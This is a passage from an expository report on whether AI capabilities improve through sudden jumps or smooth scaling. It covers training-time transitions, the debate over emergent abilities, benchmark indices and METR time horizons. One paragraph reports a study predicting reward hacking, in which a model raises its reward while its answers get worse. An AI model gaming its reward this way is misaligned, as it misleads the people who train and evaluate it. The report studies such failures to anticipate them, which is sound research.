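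A network can improve suddenly even when each of its parts changes gradually. Barez and colleagues cite controlled experiments in which many heads gradually became more like induction heads, and their combined effect produced the sharp improvement. The way networks produce probabilities helps explain this. Suppose a network chooses between two labels, and its score for the correct one (the log-odds) rises at a constant rate from −10 to +10. The probability of the correct label rises from 12 to 88 percent in the middle fifth of that time, and changes much less before and after.

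### Grammar in BERT

Chen, Shwartz-Ziv and colleagues (2023), in *Sudden Drops in the Loss*, found two linked transitions in BERT, an early transformer language model that learns by filling in hidden words. They trained the standard 12-layer version on books and Wikipedia from several random starting points. In each run, the loss fell steeply between about 20,000 and 30,000 steps.

At the start of this drop, some attention heads began to focus on grammatically connected words, such as a verb and its object. Shortly afterwards, the model became much better at picking the grammatical sentence from a pair of similar sentences. The jumps remained when the researchers used continuous measures instead of pass-or-fail scores.

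To test whether the internal structure was necessary for grammatical abilities, Chen and colleagues added a penalty for it to the training loss. The abilities then failed to emerge. Rewarding the structure made the model improve faster at first but left it worse later on. Suppressing it for only the first 3,000 steps produced a better model than normal training, though the advantage faded in longer runs. They conclude that the grammatical structure competes with other useful ways of predicting words. A jump in one ability may therefore weaken others, and the average loss shows only the net effect.

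### POLCA, a method for finding hidden jumps

In the experiments on induction and grammar, the researchers knew which skill to look for. In *Hidden Breakthroughs in Language Model Training*, Kangaslahti, Rosenfeld and Saphra (2025) wanted to find jumps without choosing a skill in advance. They treat a network's parameters as its position in a space with one dimension per parameter. Training moves the network through this space, and a given skill may depend mainly on movement in one direction. Their method, POLCA, has three steps.

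1. Choose directions. At intervals during training, the researchers compute the directions in which the loss curves most sharply, and keep each new direction at right angles to the earlier ones. They discard any direction in which movement raised the average loss over the whole run, because such movement is more likely to be oscillation than learning.

2. Split each example's change in loss. Between two saved copies of the network, a direction's contribution is roughly the slope of the example's loss in that direction times the distance moved, plus a correction for curvature. Suppose the slope is −2 in one direction and +1 in another, and the network moves 0.01 in both. The contributions are −0.02 and +0.01, but the ordinary loss shows only the total, −0.01.

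3. Group the curves. Adding up the contributions over time gives each example one curve for every direction. A clustering program then groups examples whose curves have similar shapes, on the assumption that they depend on the same skill.

The researchers tested POLCA on a transformer with 9 million parameters that learned to add three-digit numbers. In 457 + 268, the tens digit depends on 5, 6 and the 1 carried from the units. The researchers looked for groups of digits that needed a carry. When they clustered the examples by ordinary loss, the groups reflected a digit's position in the answer, and only 51 percent of the digits in the best group for carrying needed a carry. With POLCA, 97 percent did. An older method, which assigns changes in loss to individual parameters instead of directions, reached 79 percent.

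About 36 percent of the POLCA groups also had a breakthrough after step 1,000, when the average loss had already levelled off. Clustering by ordinary loss found no such groups. The researchers date a breakthrough to the point where a curve bends most, and every curve has such a point, so these figures measure how late the bends came, not how abrupt they were. The result for carrying is stronger because the clustering program had no information about which digits needed a carry.

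Kangaslahti and colleagues also applied POLCA to a model with 40 million parameters trained on Wikipedia. POLCA found groups of words with a common grammatical role, such as "to" and "from" after the first clause of a sentence. Some of the groups' curves changed suddenly while the ordinary loss on the same words stayed smooth. The researchers chose the final labels partly by hand and had no list of the true skills to compare them with. POLCA also needs copies of the network saved frequently during training, and its curvature calculations take a lot of computation, so nobody yet knows what it would find in a large model.

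### A small model trained on Shakespeare

A study from November 2025 looked for a hidden transition in the text a model writes. Hong and Hong (2025), in *Evidence of Phase Transitions in Small Transformer-Based Language Models*, trained a transformer with 3.6 million parameters to predict Shakespeare one character at a time, and repeated the experiment five times. Around steps 230 to 250 of 600, several statistics of the generated text shifted together. The average length of correct words jumped from about 1.5 to 2.5 characters, while the number of different non-words peaked and then collapsed. The training and validation losses showed no corresponding break. (The paper calls the units both steps and epochs, which would normally be very different amounts of training.)

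Hong and Hong take the agreement between these measures as evidence of a real internal reorganization. But the measures all come from the same generated text, so it isn't surprising that they moved together. A string of characters counts as correct only if the whole string appears as a word in the training text. Hong and Hong also say that the model normally wrote the character with the highest probability, so a slight change in probabilities could replace one character with another and turn a non-word into a word. The statistics could therefore jump even if the network changed smoothly. They acknowledge that they tested only one model design and one small dataset, and did not examine the network's internals.

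### Why the jumps disappear in the average

A short derivation shows how the discrete chunks of knowledge in Michaud and colleagues' quantization model add up to a power law. Suppose that each token depends on one skill, and that learning this skill lowers the loss on the token by a fixed amount d. Skill k is needed with frequency c × k^(−(a+1)), where a is positive and c makes the frequencies add up to 1. The network learns the most frequent skills first. After n skills, the reducible loss R is d times the total frequency of the skills it still lacks:

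R(n) = d × c × [(n+1)^(−(a+1)) + (n+2)^(−(a+1)) + …]

When n is large, the sum in brackets is close to the area under the curve x^(−(a+1)) from n to infinity, which is n^(−a)/a. Therefore:

R(n) ≈ (d × c/a) × n^(−a)

This is a power law in the number of skills. The next skill lowers the loss by about d × c × n^(−(a+1)), or a/n of the remaining reducible loss. If a is 0.1 and the network has learned 1,000 skills, the next one removes 0.01 percent of that loss, which is far too little to see on a chart.

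The number of skills a network learns depends on the size of the model and its dataset. If the number of skills it can hold is proportional to its parameter count N, the loss falls as N^(−a). If learning each skill takes a fixed number of examples, a network trained on D tokens learns only the skills above a cutoff frequency proportional to 1/D. The number of skills learned then grows as D^(1/(a+1)), and the loss falls as D^(−a/(a+1)).

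Suppose a network learns 1,000 skills one after another, and each removes 0.1 percent of the original reducible loss. The loss curve would look like a straight line. If one skill instead removed 20 percent and the other 999 shared the rest, the curve would have an obvious step. But learning 200 of the 0.1 percent skills in the same short period would produce the same step, so a visible drop does not prove that the network has learned a single valuable skill.

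Suppose a task needs ten particular skills out of the 1,000, and the network learns the skills in random order. When it has learned half of them, the reducible loss has fallen by half, but the chance that it has all ten is only about 1 in 1,000. When it has learned 90 percent, the chance is still only 35 percent. On average, the network learns the last of the ten when it has about 910 skills. It can then suddenly do the task, although learning that last skill moved the loss by just 0.1 percent. Anyone who knew which ten skills mattered could have counted them as the network learned them, much as the progress measures tracked the addition circuit, but someone looking only at the loss and at success on the task would have had no warning.

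### What kind of jump could make up for a slowdown

If this account is correct, ordinary scaling already consists of many small hidden transitions. The trend lines include their effect, so finding more of them would explain past progress but give no reason to expect faster progress. To make up for a slowdown, a transition would have to be unusually large or supply the missing piece of an important ability.

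Under the quantization model, large transitions should become rarer as training continues, because the network learns the most frequent skills first and each later step is smaller. An exception would be a skill that is useful almost everywhere but hard to learn because it needs several parts in place at once. Induction heads are an example, since the circuit needs two heads in different layers. A larger model might form another general-purpose circuit with more parts, but this is speculation, and whether such a circuit exists can't be inferred from the scaling law.

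Learning a pivotal skill can lower the loss only slightly. If a model lacked only one skill needed to carry out research on its own, for example, acquiring that skill could have enormous consequences without visibly changing the loss curve. This seems the more plausible way for a hidden transition to matter.

But reaching a pivotal skill could require a lot of scaling. Suppose a is 0.1 and the missing skill is ten times further down the list than the last one learned. Under the assumptions above, the model needs ten times as many parameters and about 12.6 times as much data. Training compute is proportional to the product of the two, so it has to rise about 126-fold. That would take three years if compute grew fivefold a year, and a little over five years if growth slowed to 2.5-fold a year. Developers might avoid this scaling by teaching the skill directly with targeted training data, but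 only if they knew what was missing.

### From small networks to the frontier

None of these experiments shows that a transition of this kind lies ahead of today's largest models. Barez and colleagues warn that grokking experiments differ from language-model pretraining in dataset size, weight decay and number of passes over the data, and that nobody has shown that the experiments' quantitative results carry over. The modular addition experiment, for example, used 40,000 passes over fewer than 4,000 examples, whereas developers usually train a large model on most of its text only once or a few times.

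Induction heads are better evidence about language models, but they form by about 5 billion tokens, which is only 0.05 percent of the way through training on 10 trillion tokens. The best-documented large transition happens so early that it provides little evidence about what might happen after the known gains have run out.

Small jumps do occur in more ordinary pretraining. Barez and colleagues describe a study by Chang and colleagues, who followed the loss on one million individual tokens through five training runs. The loss on some tokens rose or fell suddenly at consistent points in every run, so models get worse at some predictions while improving on average. In small synthetic experiments, a network can learn to use its context and later lose this ability while the training loss is still falling.

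Language models can also change internally before their performance improves. In one study in the same survey, circuits for recalling facts formed during a plateau, before the model's factual knowledge improved rapidly. But nearly all the evidence for such warning signs is retrospective, because researchers identified the finished mechanism first and then traced it back through saved copies of the model. A convincing test would be to choose a measure before a large training run, use it to predict when an ability will appear, and publish the prediction before the result is known.

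Reinforcement learning could produce sudden jumps for a different reason. When a model receives a reward only for a correct final answer, it has little to learn from while it rarely succeeds. In the simplest case, one parameter sets the log-odds of a correct answer and training follows the average gradient of the reward. The probability of success p then rises at a rate proportional to p² × (1 − p)². A model that starts at 1 percent and trains until it reaches 90 percent spends about 78 percent of that time getting to 10 percent. Practical methods are more complicated, but they can have the same problem with rare rewards.

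There is some evidence of concentrated learning in reinforcement learning outside language. Nanda and colleagues cite work which found that AlphaZero, a program that learned chess by playing against itself, acquired many human chess concepts between 10,000 and 30,000 training steps. For language models, Barez and colleagues describe a 2026 study of training on human preferences. A statistical model used measurements taken during training to predict later reward hacking, in which a model earns more reward while the quality of its answers falls. Given one case that led to reward hacking and one that did not, it would rank the first as the higher risk about 82 percent of the time. The study predicted a failure rather than a new ability, but it suggests that measurements during reinforcement learning can give some advance warning.

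The simple model of rare rewards also suggests that developers could detect early progress by making many attempts at each problem. At a success rate of 1 percent, a benchmark of 100 problems with one attempt each would record about one success, which is easy to dismiss as luck. With 1,000 attempts at each problem, there would be about 1,000 successes, and a rise from 1 to 2 percent would be obvious long before the steep part of the curve. But if the model's success rate is effectively zero, extra attempts reveal nothing, and reinforcement learning has no reward to build on.

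## Comparisons across model sizes: are emergent abilities real jumps?

Researchers compare finished models of different sizes to learn whether a larger model will do something smaller ones cannot, since a sudden improvement during one training run doesn't show this. Since 2022, they have disagreed about whether the jumps in these comparisons are real or come from how they score the answers.

### The original claim

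Wei, Tay and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, call an ability emergent if smaller models lack it and larger models have it. As scale increases, scores stay close to random guessing and then rise well above it, a pattern they also call a phase transition. Their main examples come from five families of language models: GPT-3, LaMDA, PaLM, Gopher and Chinchilla. In most of the tests, the prompt contained a few solved examples followed by a new question, which the model answered without further training.

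GPT-3 models scored close to zero on a set of arithmetic problems, including three-digit addition, until training compute reached about 2 × 10^22 operations. LaMDA needed about 10^23. MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering 57 subjects, had a higher threshold. Models trained with about 10^22 operations did no better than guessing, while those trained with 3 to 5 × 10^23 did substantially better.

A third case bears on the choice between scaling and a new paradigm. In the Word in Context test, a model must judge whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences. GPT-3 did no better than chance when given only one example, and its developers suggested that the architecture or the training objective might be the cause. They proposed training a similarly large model that reads text in both directions. Google's PaLM kept the usual one-directional design and beat chance when trained with 2.5 ×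 10^24 operations. A different architecture was therefore not necessary, though it might have solved the problem with less compute.

The next smaller PaLM model used about a tenth of the compute. Two model sizes are too few to show whether the ability appeared suddenly or grew steadily between them. If frontier compute grows fivefold a year, a tenfold increase takes about 17 months, so a developer could see the ability appear suddenly or improve gradually over that time.

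Some techniques also helped only above a certain scale. Chain-of-thought prompting, in which a model writes out intermediate steps, beat ordinary prompting only in models trained with more than about 10^23 operations. Anyone who tested it only on small models would have had good reason to drop it, yet reasoning models later built on the same idea. Tuning models to follow instructions hurt the performance of models with 8 billion parameters or fewer and improved that of much larger ones, but another group soon got it to work in smaller models of a different design. Wei and colleagues therefore warn that the scale at which an ability appears can change with better data or training.

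### How scoring can create a jump

Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023), in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, argue that many of these jumps come from the metric, the rule that turns a model's answers into a score. Suppose a model gets each token right with probability p, independently. The probability that it gets all L tokens right is p^L, while the expected number of wrong tokens is L × (1 − p), which falls linearly as p rises.

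| Chance that each token is right | Expected errors in 5 tokens | Chance that all 5 are right | Chance that all 50 are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2.5 | 3% | almost 0% |
| 0.9 | 0.5 | 59% | 0.5% |
| 0.99 | 0.05 | 95% | 61% |
| 0.999 | 0.005 | 99.5% | 95% |

With 50-token answers, a grader who gives no partial credit would judge the model hopeless at p = 0.9 and fairly good at p = 0.99. Most of the improvement comes before p reaches 0.9 if the answers are only five tokens long.

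If the loss per token falls as a power law in the number of parameters, then the probability of a correct token, p = e^(−loss), rises smoothly with model size. So does the probability of getting all L tokens of an answer right, e^(−L × loss). But on a chart with a logarithmic size axis, this second probability stays near zero over a wide range of sizes and then climbs steeply. A small test can make the climb look even more abrupt, because a low but rising success rate often shows up as zero. Having few large models to compare has a similar effect.

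The researchers tested this explanation by having four GPT-3 models, with 350 million to 175 billion parameters, multiply two-digit numbers and add four-digit numbers. When only exact answers counted, accuracy on the longer answers jumped at the largest sizes. The researchers then scored the same answers by how many tokens someone would have to insert, delete or replace to correct them, and performance improved smoothly with model size. When they generated more test problems, even the smallest model scored above chance on exact answers. Accuracy also fell roughly geometrically with the length of the answer, as p^L implies.

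They also examined claimed cases from BIG-Bench, a collection of more than 200 tasks for language models. They looked for candidates with an "emergence score", which divides the total change in performance by the typical change between neighbouring model sizes. Task results of 0, 10, 20, 30 and 40 percent give an emergence score of 4, while results of 1, 2, 1, 2 and 40 percent give 39. By this measure, at most 5 of 39 metrics in the collection produced possible emergent abilities. All the cases in a list that Wei had compiled by hand came from 4 metrics, and two of these accounted for more than 92 percent of the cases. Those two were exact string match, which requires the whole answer to be right, and multiple-choice grade, which gives full credit if the correct option has the highest probability and none otherwise.

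The 92 percent is hard to interpret without knowing how many tasks use those two metrics. A more direct test used LaMDA's published outputs. On tasks where LaMDA's scores had jumped under the multiple-choice grade, the jumps disappeared under the Brier score, which measures the squared error of the probabilities the model gives to the options.

Schaeffer and colleagues also created jumps on purpose. They trained small networks to compress and reconstruct photographs, and the average error fell steadily as the networks grew. When they instead counted the images whose error was below a chosen cutoff, the ability to reconstruct images seemed to appear suddenly.

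This shows that a metric can create a jump, but not that metrics created all the reported ones. The paper says that language models may have emergent abilities. Schaeffer was less cautious, telling Stanford's AI institute, HAI, that the mirage "only exists because of the programmers' choice of metric". Quanta Magazine reported that other scientists thought the work did not fully dispel the idea of emergence.

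One reason for doubt is how quickly the jumps happen. For the chance of a correct five-token answer to rise from 3 to 59 percent, the loss per token must fall from 0.69 to 0.11, a factor of 6.6. If it fell as slowly as the average pretraining loss, with an exponent of 0.05, this would take about 10^16 times as much compute. But GPT-3's accuracy on four- and five-digit arithmetic jumped between two models whose compute differed by a factor of about 13. The loss on arithmetic must therefore fall far faster than the average loss, and the p^L calculation doesn't explain why.

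On a multiple-choice test, a tiny change in the model's probabilities can flip the score on a single question from 0 to 1. But if questions flip at different model sizes, the flips should average out, as small jumps do in the loss. The average score jumps only if many questions flip at about the same model size.

### Thresholds in the loss

In *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*, Du, Zeng and colleagues (2024) compared models by pretraining loss instead of size. They found thresholds in performance on multiple-choice tests that remained even with a continuous metric. Size alone can be a poor guide to performance. LLaMA-13B, with 13 billion parameters, outperforms the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3 on MMLU because it was trained on more and better-filtered text.

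The researchers trained models with 1.5, 6 and 32 billion parameters on 2.5 to 3 trillion tokens and tested copies saved during training. They also trained 28 smaller models on 33 to 500 billion tokens. All the models had the same architecture and were trained on the same mixture of English and Chinese text. On 12 tests, models with the same loss scored about the same, whatever their size.

On eight of the tests, scores improved from the start as the loss fell. On the other four, scores stayed at chance until the loss fell to about 2.2. Those four were MMLU, C-Eval (a similar Chinese exam), GSM8K (math word problems), and a Chinese translation of GSM8K.

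Du and colleagues repeated the analysis of the two exams with continuous metrics. The probability that a model gave to the correct option also stayed flat until the loss reached the threshold. The Brier score improved earlier, but only because the models were becoming less overconfident. Suppose a model picks one of four options at random, gives it a probability of 0.7, and gives each of the others 0.1. Its expected Brier score is 1.02, where lower is better. If it instead gives every option 0.25, its score improves to 0.75, although it is no better at identifying the correct option. The models in the study scored no better than 0.75 until they passed the threshold. Some of LaMDA's smooth improvement under the Brier score could have the same cause.

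This is good evidence that scoring alone doesn't explain the pattern on the two exams. The evidence for mathematics is weaker because the researchers counted only exact answers there. The pattern is also milder than the word "jump" suggests, since the slope of the curve changed abruptly but its level did not. After the threshold, scores climbed gradually as the loss kept falling.

Even a small reduction in loss can require much more compute. Suppose the floor of the loss is 1.7, the best existing model has a loss of 2.3, and the threshold is 2.2. To reach the threshold, the reducible loss must fall from 0.6 to 0.5. This takes about 38 times the compute with a scaling exponent of 0.05, and about 6 times with an exponent of 0.10. The 2.2 threshold applies only to this study's text and tokenizer, so other developers can't use it to locate a threshold for their own models.

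### Luck in a single training run

Most comparisons include only one model of each size. In *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025) trained hundreds of small transformers at each size, changing only the random seed, which determines the starting parameters and the order of the training data. They trained the models to add numbers of up to 35 digits, then tested them on 40-digit numbers.

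At many sizes, the models split into a group that handled the longer numbers well and a group that handled them badly. As size increased, the share of successful models and their average accuracy rose gradually, but the most common result jumped once the successful group became the larger one. On a related counting task, performance improved almost linearly with size for some choices of seeds and jumped suddenly for others.

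They also found a real threshold. One-layer models never learned to handle the longer numbers, however wide they were, even though they were perfectly accurate at the lengths they were trained on. When the researchers added layers while keeping the width fixed, highly successful models appeared abruptly at three layers, though most models succeeded only at larger sizes. Successful and unsuccessful models remained distinct groups on a continuous score, the loss on the worst token of each answer.

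Training hundreds of large language models would cost too much, so the researchers approximated it with two models from Alibaba's Qwen2.5 family. They replaced the parameters in the last attention layer and the output layer with random values 80 times, and retrained each version on a mixture of news and MMLU questions. When MMLU made up 10 percent of the mixture, the versions with 0.5 billion parameters split into two groups, one scoring near 0 percent on MMLU and the other 25 percent or more. All the versions with 1.5 billion parameters scored around 25 percent or higher. The split in the smaller model also appeared in the loss.

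Since random guessing among four options scores 25 percent, most of this difference came from whether a version gave a valid answer at all, and much less came from differences in subject knowledge. Zhao and colleagues think that learning the answer format also causes the jumps on MMLU in ordinary scaling. But the format doesn't fully explain the loss thresholds, because Du's group also used a reading test with a similar multiple-choice format, and scores on it improved from the start. Du's group suspects that the difficulty of the questions explains why the two tests differ.

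If seeds matter this much in large models, one failed run is weak evidence about what models of that size can learn. Suppose a model has a 10 percent chance of acquiring a skill at one size, 30 percent at the next and 50 percent at the one after that. A developer who trains one model at each size has a 32 percent chance of seeing three failures, and might conclude that the threshold lies higher, even though another run at the third size with a new seed would succeed half the time. Nobody has tested whether seeds matter this much at the frontier, where each additional run is extremely expensive.

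### When a smooth improvement still matters

People often need a whole task done correctly, so partial credit is often worth little to them. Suppose an AI agent has to complete 100 steps in a row and any error ruins the result. If it gets each step right 99 percent of the time, it succeeds on 37 percent of tasks. At 99.9 percent, it succeeds on 90 percent. The smooth measure, accuracy per step, has improved by less than one percentage point, but the agent has gone from needing constant checking to being useful on its own.

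Real errors are not independent, and an agent can sometimes correct them. If the first agent corrected half of its mistakes, it would succeed on 61 percent of tasks even if it made just as many. A practical threshold can therefore depend on skills that the score for individual steps doesn't measure.

Even a tiny reduction in loss could take a model across the threshold at which people are willing to rely on it, which partly answers the pessimistic reading of scaling laws. But different tasks have different thresholds. If errors are independent, an agent that gets each step right 99 percent of the time has an even chance of finishing a task of about 69 steps. At 99.9 percent, this rises to about 693 steps. If valuable tasks come in many lengths, more of them become possible as reliability improves, and total usefulness may grow without any obvious jump. A sudden economic effect would require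 many valuable tasks to become feasible at about the same level of reliability.

### Predicting an ability before it appears

In *Why are LLMs' abilities emergent?* (2025), the philosopher Vladimír Havlík objects that the argument over metrics misses the real nature of emergence. He treats an emergent ability, such as recognizing cats, as a property of the whole network that nobody can derive from the behaviour of individual neurons. But an ability could be emergent in this sense and still improve gradually with scale. For anyone planning around future AI, it matters more whether the improvement is predictable.

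If Schaeffer's explanation applies, researchers may be able to predict a larger model's performance fairly easily by measuring the probability of each correct token in small models, extrapolating it, and calculating the chance that the whole answer is correct. This works only if the underlying measure already changes in small models. On the two exams in Du's study, the probability of the correct answer was flat before the threshold, so there was no trend to extrapolate.

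Fine-tuning, or training a finished model further on examples of a particular task, offers a way to predict emergent abilities. *Predicting Emergent Capabilities by Finetuning* (2024) reports that fine-tuning makes abilities appear in weaker models than they otherwise would, and that the amount of fine-tuning data determines how far the threshold moves. Suppose an ability appears at 10^22 operations with 10,000 examples, at 3 × 10^22 with 1,000, and at 10^23 with 100. If the pattern continued, a model with 10 examples would need about 3 × 10^23. Researchers could use this pattern to estimate the threshold for ordinary prompting before anyone had trained a model that large.

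The same paper proposes using this to give policymakers time to prepare for dangerous abilities, such as deception or help with biological weapons. An estimate is more useful for policy than a general claim that surprises are possible, because it can be checked against the next model. But researchers must know which ability to test and have examples of it. Good examples are harder to collect for original research than for an exam, and a long project may need several skills that can't all be learned from one dataset.

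Ordinary curve fitting has a poor record on individual tasks. *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks* (2025) re-examined data and models from two existing studies and found no predictable scaling law in most cases, even when the training and validation text stayed the same. Performance jumped on some tasks, fell before rising on others, and showed no clear trend on others. A fit that worked in one setting could also fail in another, so the close match between loss and performance in Du's experiments may not hold if a developer changes the training data. The paper limits its conclusion to current practice, and better measurement might make performance on some of these tasks predictable.

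A more flexible formula can describe many of these shapes. Caballero, Gupta and colleagues (2022), in *Broken Neural Scaling Laws*, use power laws whose slopes change at one or more points. They report considerably more accurate extrapolations than with other formulas, including for tasks such as arithmetic where improvement comes late and steeply. With one break, the curve has this form:

y(x) = a + b × x^(−c) × [1 + (x/d)^(1/f)]^(−g × f)

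Here y is the error, x is the scale and a is the floor. The break is centred at scale d, f sets how gradual it is, and g is the extra steepness after it. When x is much smaller than d, the term (x/d)^(1/f) is close to zero and the bracket is close to 1, so the formula reduces to the ordinary power law a + b × x^(−c), without d, f or g.

Suppose f and g are both 0.5. At a tenth of the scale of the break, the error above the floor is only 0.25 percent lower than it would be without a break, a difference that ordinary variation between training runs could easily hide. It is 16 percent lower at the break and 68 percent lower at ten times that scale. A more gradual break would give more warning. With f = 2, the error is already 24 percent lower at a tenth of the scale. If the break is sharp, curves with and without a later bend can fit the earlier data equally well, so the formula can extrapolate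 through the bend only when the data contain some trace of it.

### Thresholds above today's largest models

The public comparisons cover only models trained with far less compute than today's frontier models. PaLM, the largest model in Wei's examples, used 2.5 × 10^24 training operations, about 1/200 of Epoch AI's estimate for Grok 4. Du's largest model had 32 billion parameters and was trained on 2.5 trillion tokens, which took roughly 5 × 10^23 operations, or about 1/1,000 of the Grok 4 estimate. Neither study included today's extensive reinforcement learning, which could move a threshold or reveal an ability that prompting alone had missed.

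Within that range, Wei's list puts the thresholds for different abilities under ordinary prompting anywhere from 1.3 × 10^22 to 2.5 × 10^24 operations, a factor of nearly 200. If future thresholds are equally scattered, a broad measure of capability could keep rising smoothly while individual abilities jump. For further scaling to produce a sudden general advance, many thresholds would have to coincide, or one ability would have to make many others possible.

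Du's four tests share a threshold, which is some evidence that thresholds can coincide. But two of the tests use the same mathematical problems in different languages, and the other two are similar exams, so the shared threshold covers at most two kinds of task. Du and colleagues also say that new thresholds at larger scales are not guaranteed.

Wei and colleagues suggested looking for future emergent abilities among tasks that existing models could not do, of which BIG-Bench had dozens in 2022. More scale can make such a task solvable, as it did for Word in Context, but a list of past successes doesn't show how often this happens, because it leaves out the tasks on which scaling kept failing. A fairer test would be to choose a set of tasks that every current model fails, test several larger models trained in the same way on all of them, and count how many each model solves. Counting the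 failures as well as the successes would give the first estimate of how likely another tenfold increase in compute is to bring an ability that no smaller model had.

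## The record of frontier models: did new methods bend the trend?

Public test scores for the strongest models released since 2023 allow a more direct check on whether a new method has ever changed the pace of progress. The clearest candidate is reasoning models, which arrived in September 2024. Scores from that time show both a jump in level and a change in rate.

### Putting many tests on one scale

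A single benchmark, or standard set of test problems, is often useful for only a year or two, because models soon get nearly everything right. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, joined 38 benchmarks into one scale, and their method is the basis of the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). They collected 1,324 scores from 179 models and assumed that each score follows this formula:

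score = σ(α × (C − D))

C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty, and α sets how steeply scores rise with capability. The S-shaped function σ converts any number into a value between 0 and 1, and a model whose capability equals the difficulty should score 50 percent. A program searches for the values of C, D and α that best fit all the scores at once. Researchers can use the fitted values to compare two models that never took the same test, as long as other models' scores link those tests.

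The formula contains no dates or compute figures, so steady growth is not built into it. Its units are arbitrary, because a shifted or stretched scale would fit the scores equally well. Epoch AI sets the scale by assigning 130 to Claude 3.5 Sonnet (June 2024) and 150 to GPT-5 (August 2025).

The forum post *General capability* objects that the distances on such a scale depend on modelling assumptions, as they do with IQ. Going from 130 to 140 may not be the same gain in ability as going from 150 to 160. If the upper part of the scale is stretched, steady progress will look like acceleration. The ranking of the models is more reliable evidence than the distances between them.

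### The acceleration of 2024

Epoch AI fitted two connected straight lines to the scores of the 17 models that set a new ECI record between December 2021 and December 2025. The best fit rises by 8.3 points a year until April 8, 2024, and by 15.5 points a year afterwards. Repeating the fit on resampled data gave a speed-up of 1.3 to 3.1 times.

The faster pace has continued. Epoch AI, using data up to August 2026, finds that the record has risen by 14 points a year since September 2024. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, scored 167. The trend line's value for that date was 165.3, with a 90 percent prediction interval of 162 to 170.8.

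Ho and colleagues' test for acceleration gave false positives 38 percent of the time on simulated data with no acceleration. On the real data, it found a 1.95-fold speed-up from April 2024, just below the twofold threshold they had chosen.

Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) used a harder test, fitting eight kinds of curve to earlier data and checking how well each predicted later data. It covered four measures: the ECI; an index of mathematics benchmarks; the length of tasks that models can complete; and WeirdML, a set of machine-learning problems. The first three had clearly accelerated. Separate straight lines for reasoning and non-reasoning models predicted them best overall, but several smoothly accelerating curves did almost as well on individual measures. The data therefore support an acceleration but do not show whether it was sudden.

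WeirdML showed no acceleration. It gives a model five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools, unlike the conditions in which developers have recently trained their models. It also has only about a year of data from before reasoning models, so a change could easily have gone undetected. But the three measures that did accelerate rely heavily on programming and mathematics, where a computer can check the answer and reinforcement learning works well. Progress in work that is harder to check may not have sped up as much.

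### What reasoning models contributed

Reasoning models seem to have come too late to be the cause. OpenAI released the first ones on September 12, 2024, five months after the estimated change in April. Even the latest date in Epoch AI's 90 percent interval, August 19, is before that release.

The April date probably results from how Epoch AI fitted the lines, which had to meet at the point of change. Epoch AI later fitted reasoning models and other models separately. On September 12, 2024, the line for reasoning models stood at 137.3 and the line for the others at 132.6. Extended backwards, the steeper reasoning-model line crosses the other in February 2024. A sudden jump in September would therefore make two connected lines bend several months too early, so reasoning models would produce a date around April.

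The level jump is the gap of 4.7 points, equal to about nine months of progress at the earlier rate of a little over 6 points a year. The change in rate soon mattered more than the jump, because at 14 points a year the new line gained another 4.7 points on the old one in about seven months.

Other things changed during those months, so the two lines don't isolate the effect of reasoning training. Two models from the Chinese developer DeepSeek allow a closer comparison because they share the same pretraining. V3, released in December 2024, scored 133.1 on the ECI. The reasoning model R1, released less than four weeks later, scored 139.7, a gain of 6.6 points that would have taken about a year at the old rate. According to the compute estimates in Epoch AI's data, the additional training used only about 18 percent more compute. Two versions of Alibaba's Qwen3-235B from July 2025, one trained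 for reasoning and one not, differ by 5.7 points.

The gain from V3 to R1 looks smaller in terms of task length. At a 50 percent success rate, R1 could complete tasks that take a skilled person 27 minutes, compared with 18 minutes for V3. That difference equals about four months of progress at the earlier rate, and the uncertainty ranges of the two estimates overlap. Part of R1's advantage comes from using more computation on every answer, because it writes out long chains of reasoning.

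Ho and colleagues call reasoning models a paradigm shift. If a paradigm shift must replace the core architecture or learning procedure, DeepSeek's models suggest that reasoning models are an evolution instead, because R1 kept V3's pretrained network and added a further stage of training. That evolution was enough to roughly double the pace of improvement on the ECI, the broadest available index. In November 2024, when reports of a plateau in pretraining were fresh, The Obsolete Newsletter expected AI to keep improving, but more slowly than over the previous dozen years. Progress on the ECI sped up instead. A slowdown in one form of scaling is therefore weak evidence that only a new paradigm can restore progress.

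### METR's time horizons

METR, a research organization that evaluates AI systems, measures progress in a unit that is easier to interpret. It records how long skilled people take to complete a set of tasks, mostly in software, and fits a curve to each model's success rate as the tasks get longer. The length at which the curve passes 50 percent is the model's time horizon. This length has grown roughly exponentially, but estimates of how fast differ widely:

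| Period | METR's task suite | Doubling time | Growth per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 to 2025 | Original | about 7 months | 3.3 times |
| Since 2023 | Original | 165 days | 4.6 times |
| Since 2023 | Revised | 131 days | 6.9 times |
| Since 2024 | Revised | 89 days | 17 times |

The second and third rows differ because METR changed how it measures the models. In January 2026, METR (2026) released a larger suite of tasks, changed the infrastructure it runs the tests on, and measured existing models again. GPT-4's time horizon fell from 5.4 minutes to 3.5, while GPT-5's rose from 137 minutes to about 213. In the old measurements, the horizon had doubled 4.7 times in the 29 months between those two models, or once every 187 days. In the new ones, it had doubled 5.9 times, or once every 148 days. METR notes that the new doubling time is within the uncertainty of the old one.

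The 89-day figure is based on fewer models over a shorter period, so it is more sensitive to where the period begins and ends. METR also revised its modelling in March 2026, which lowered its horizon estimates for recent models by up to 20 percent.

The forum post *METR Time Horizons* estimates recent growth at about tenfold a year, compared with threefold before 2024, and predicts that it will slow in 2026 or 2027. Like Ord, it argues that scaling up reinforcement learning added little to total training compute only while reinforcement learning was a small share of it. If this is right, the steeper trend since 2024 is a one-time jump in level spread over several years, and growth should then return to roughly its old rate.

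The ECI showed no sign of this through September 2026. METR's data can't settle the question because its tasks are now too short for the strongest models. A 50 percent horizon estimate is reliable only if the suite contains tasks that the model often fails. When a model succeeds at nearly every task, METR has to extend the fitted curve beyond the longest tasks, and a few results can change the estimate a lot. Even on the original suite, the central estimate for Claude Opus 4.5 was 4.8 hours, with an interval from under 2 hours to over 20. METR now treats any horizon above 16 hours as unreliable.

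Longer tasks would fix this, but someone has to write them and pay skilled people to complete them, which becomes more expensive as tasks grow from hours to weeks. METR warns in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* that it may skip some models because its capacity is limited.

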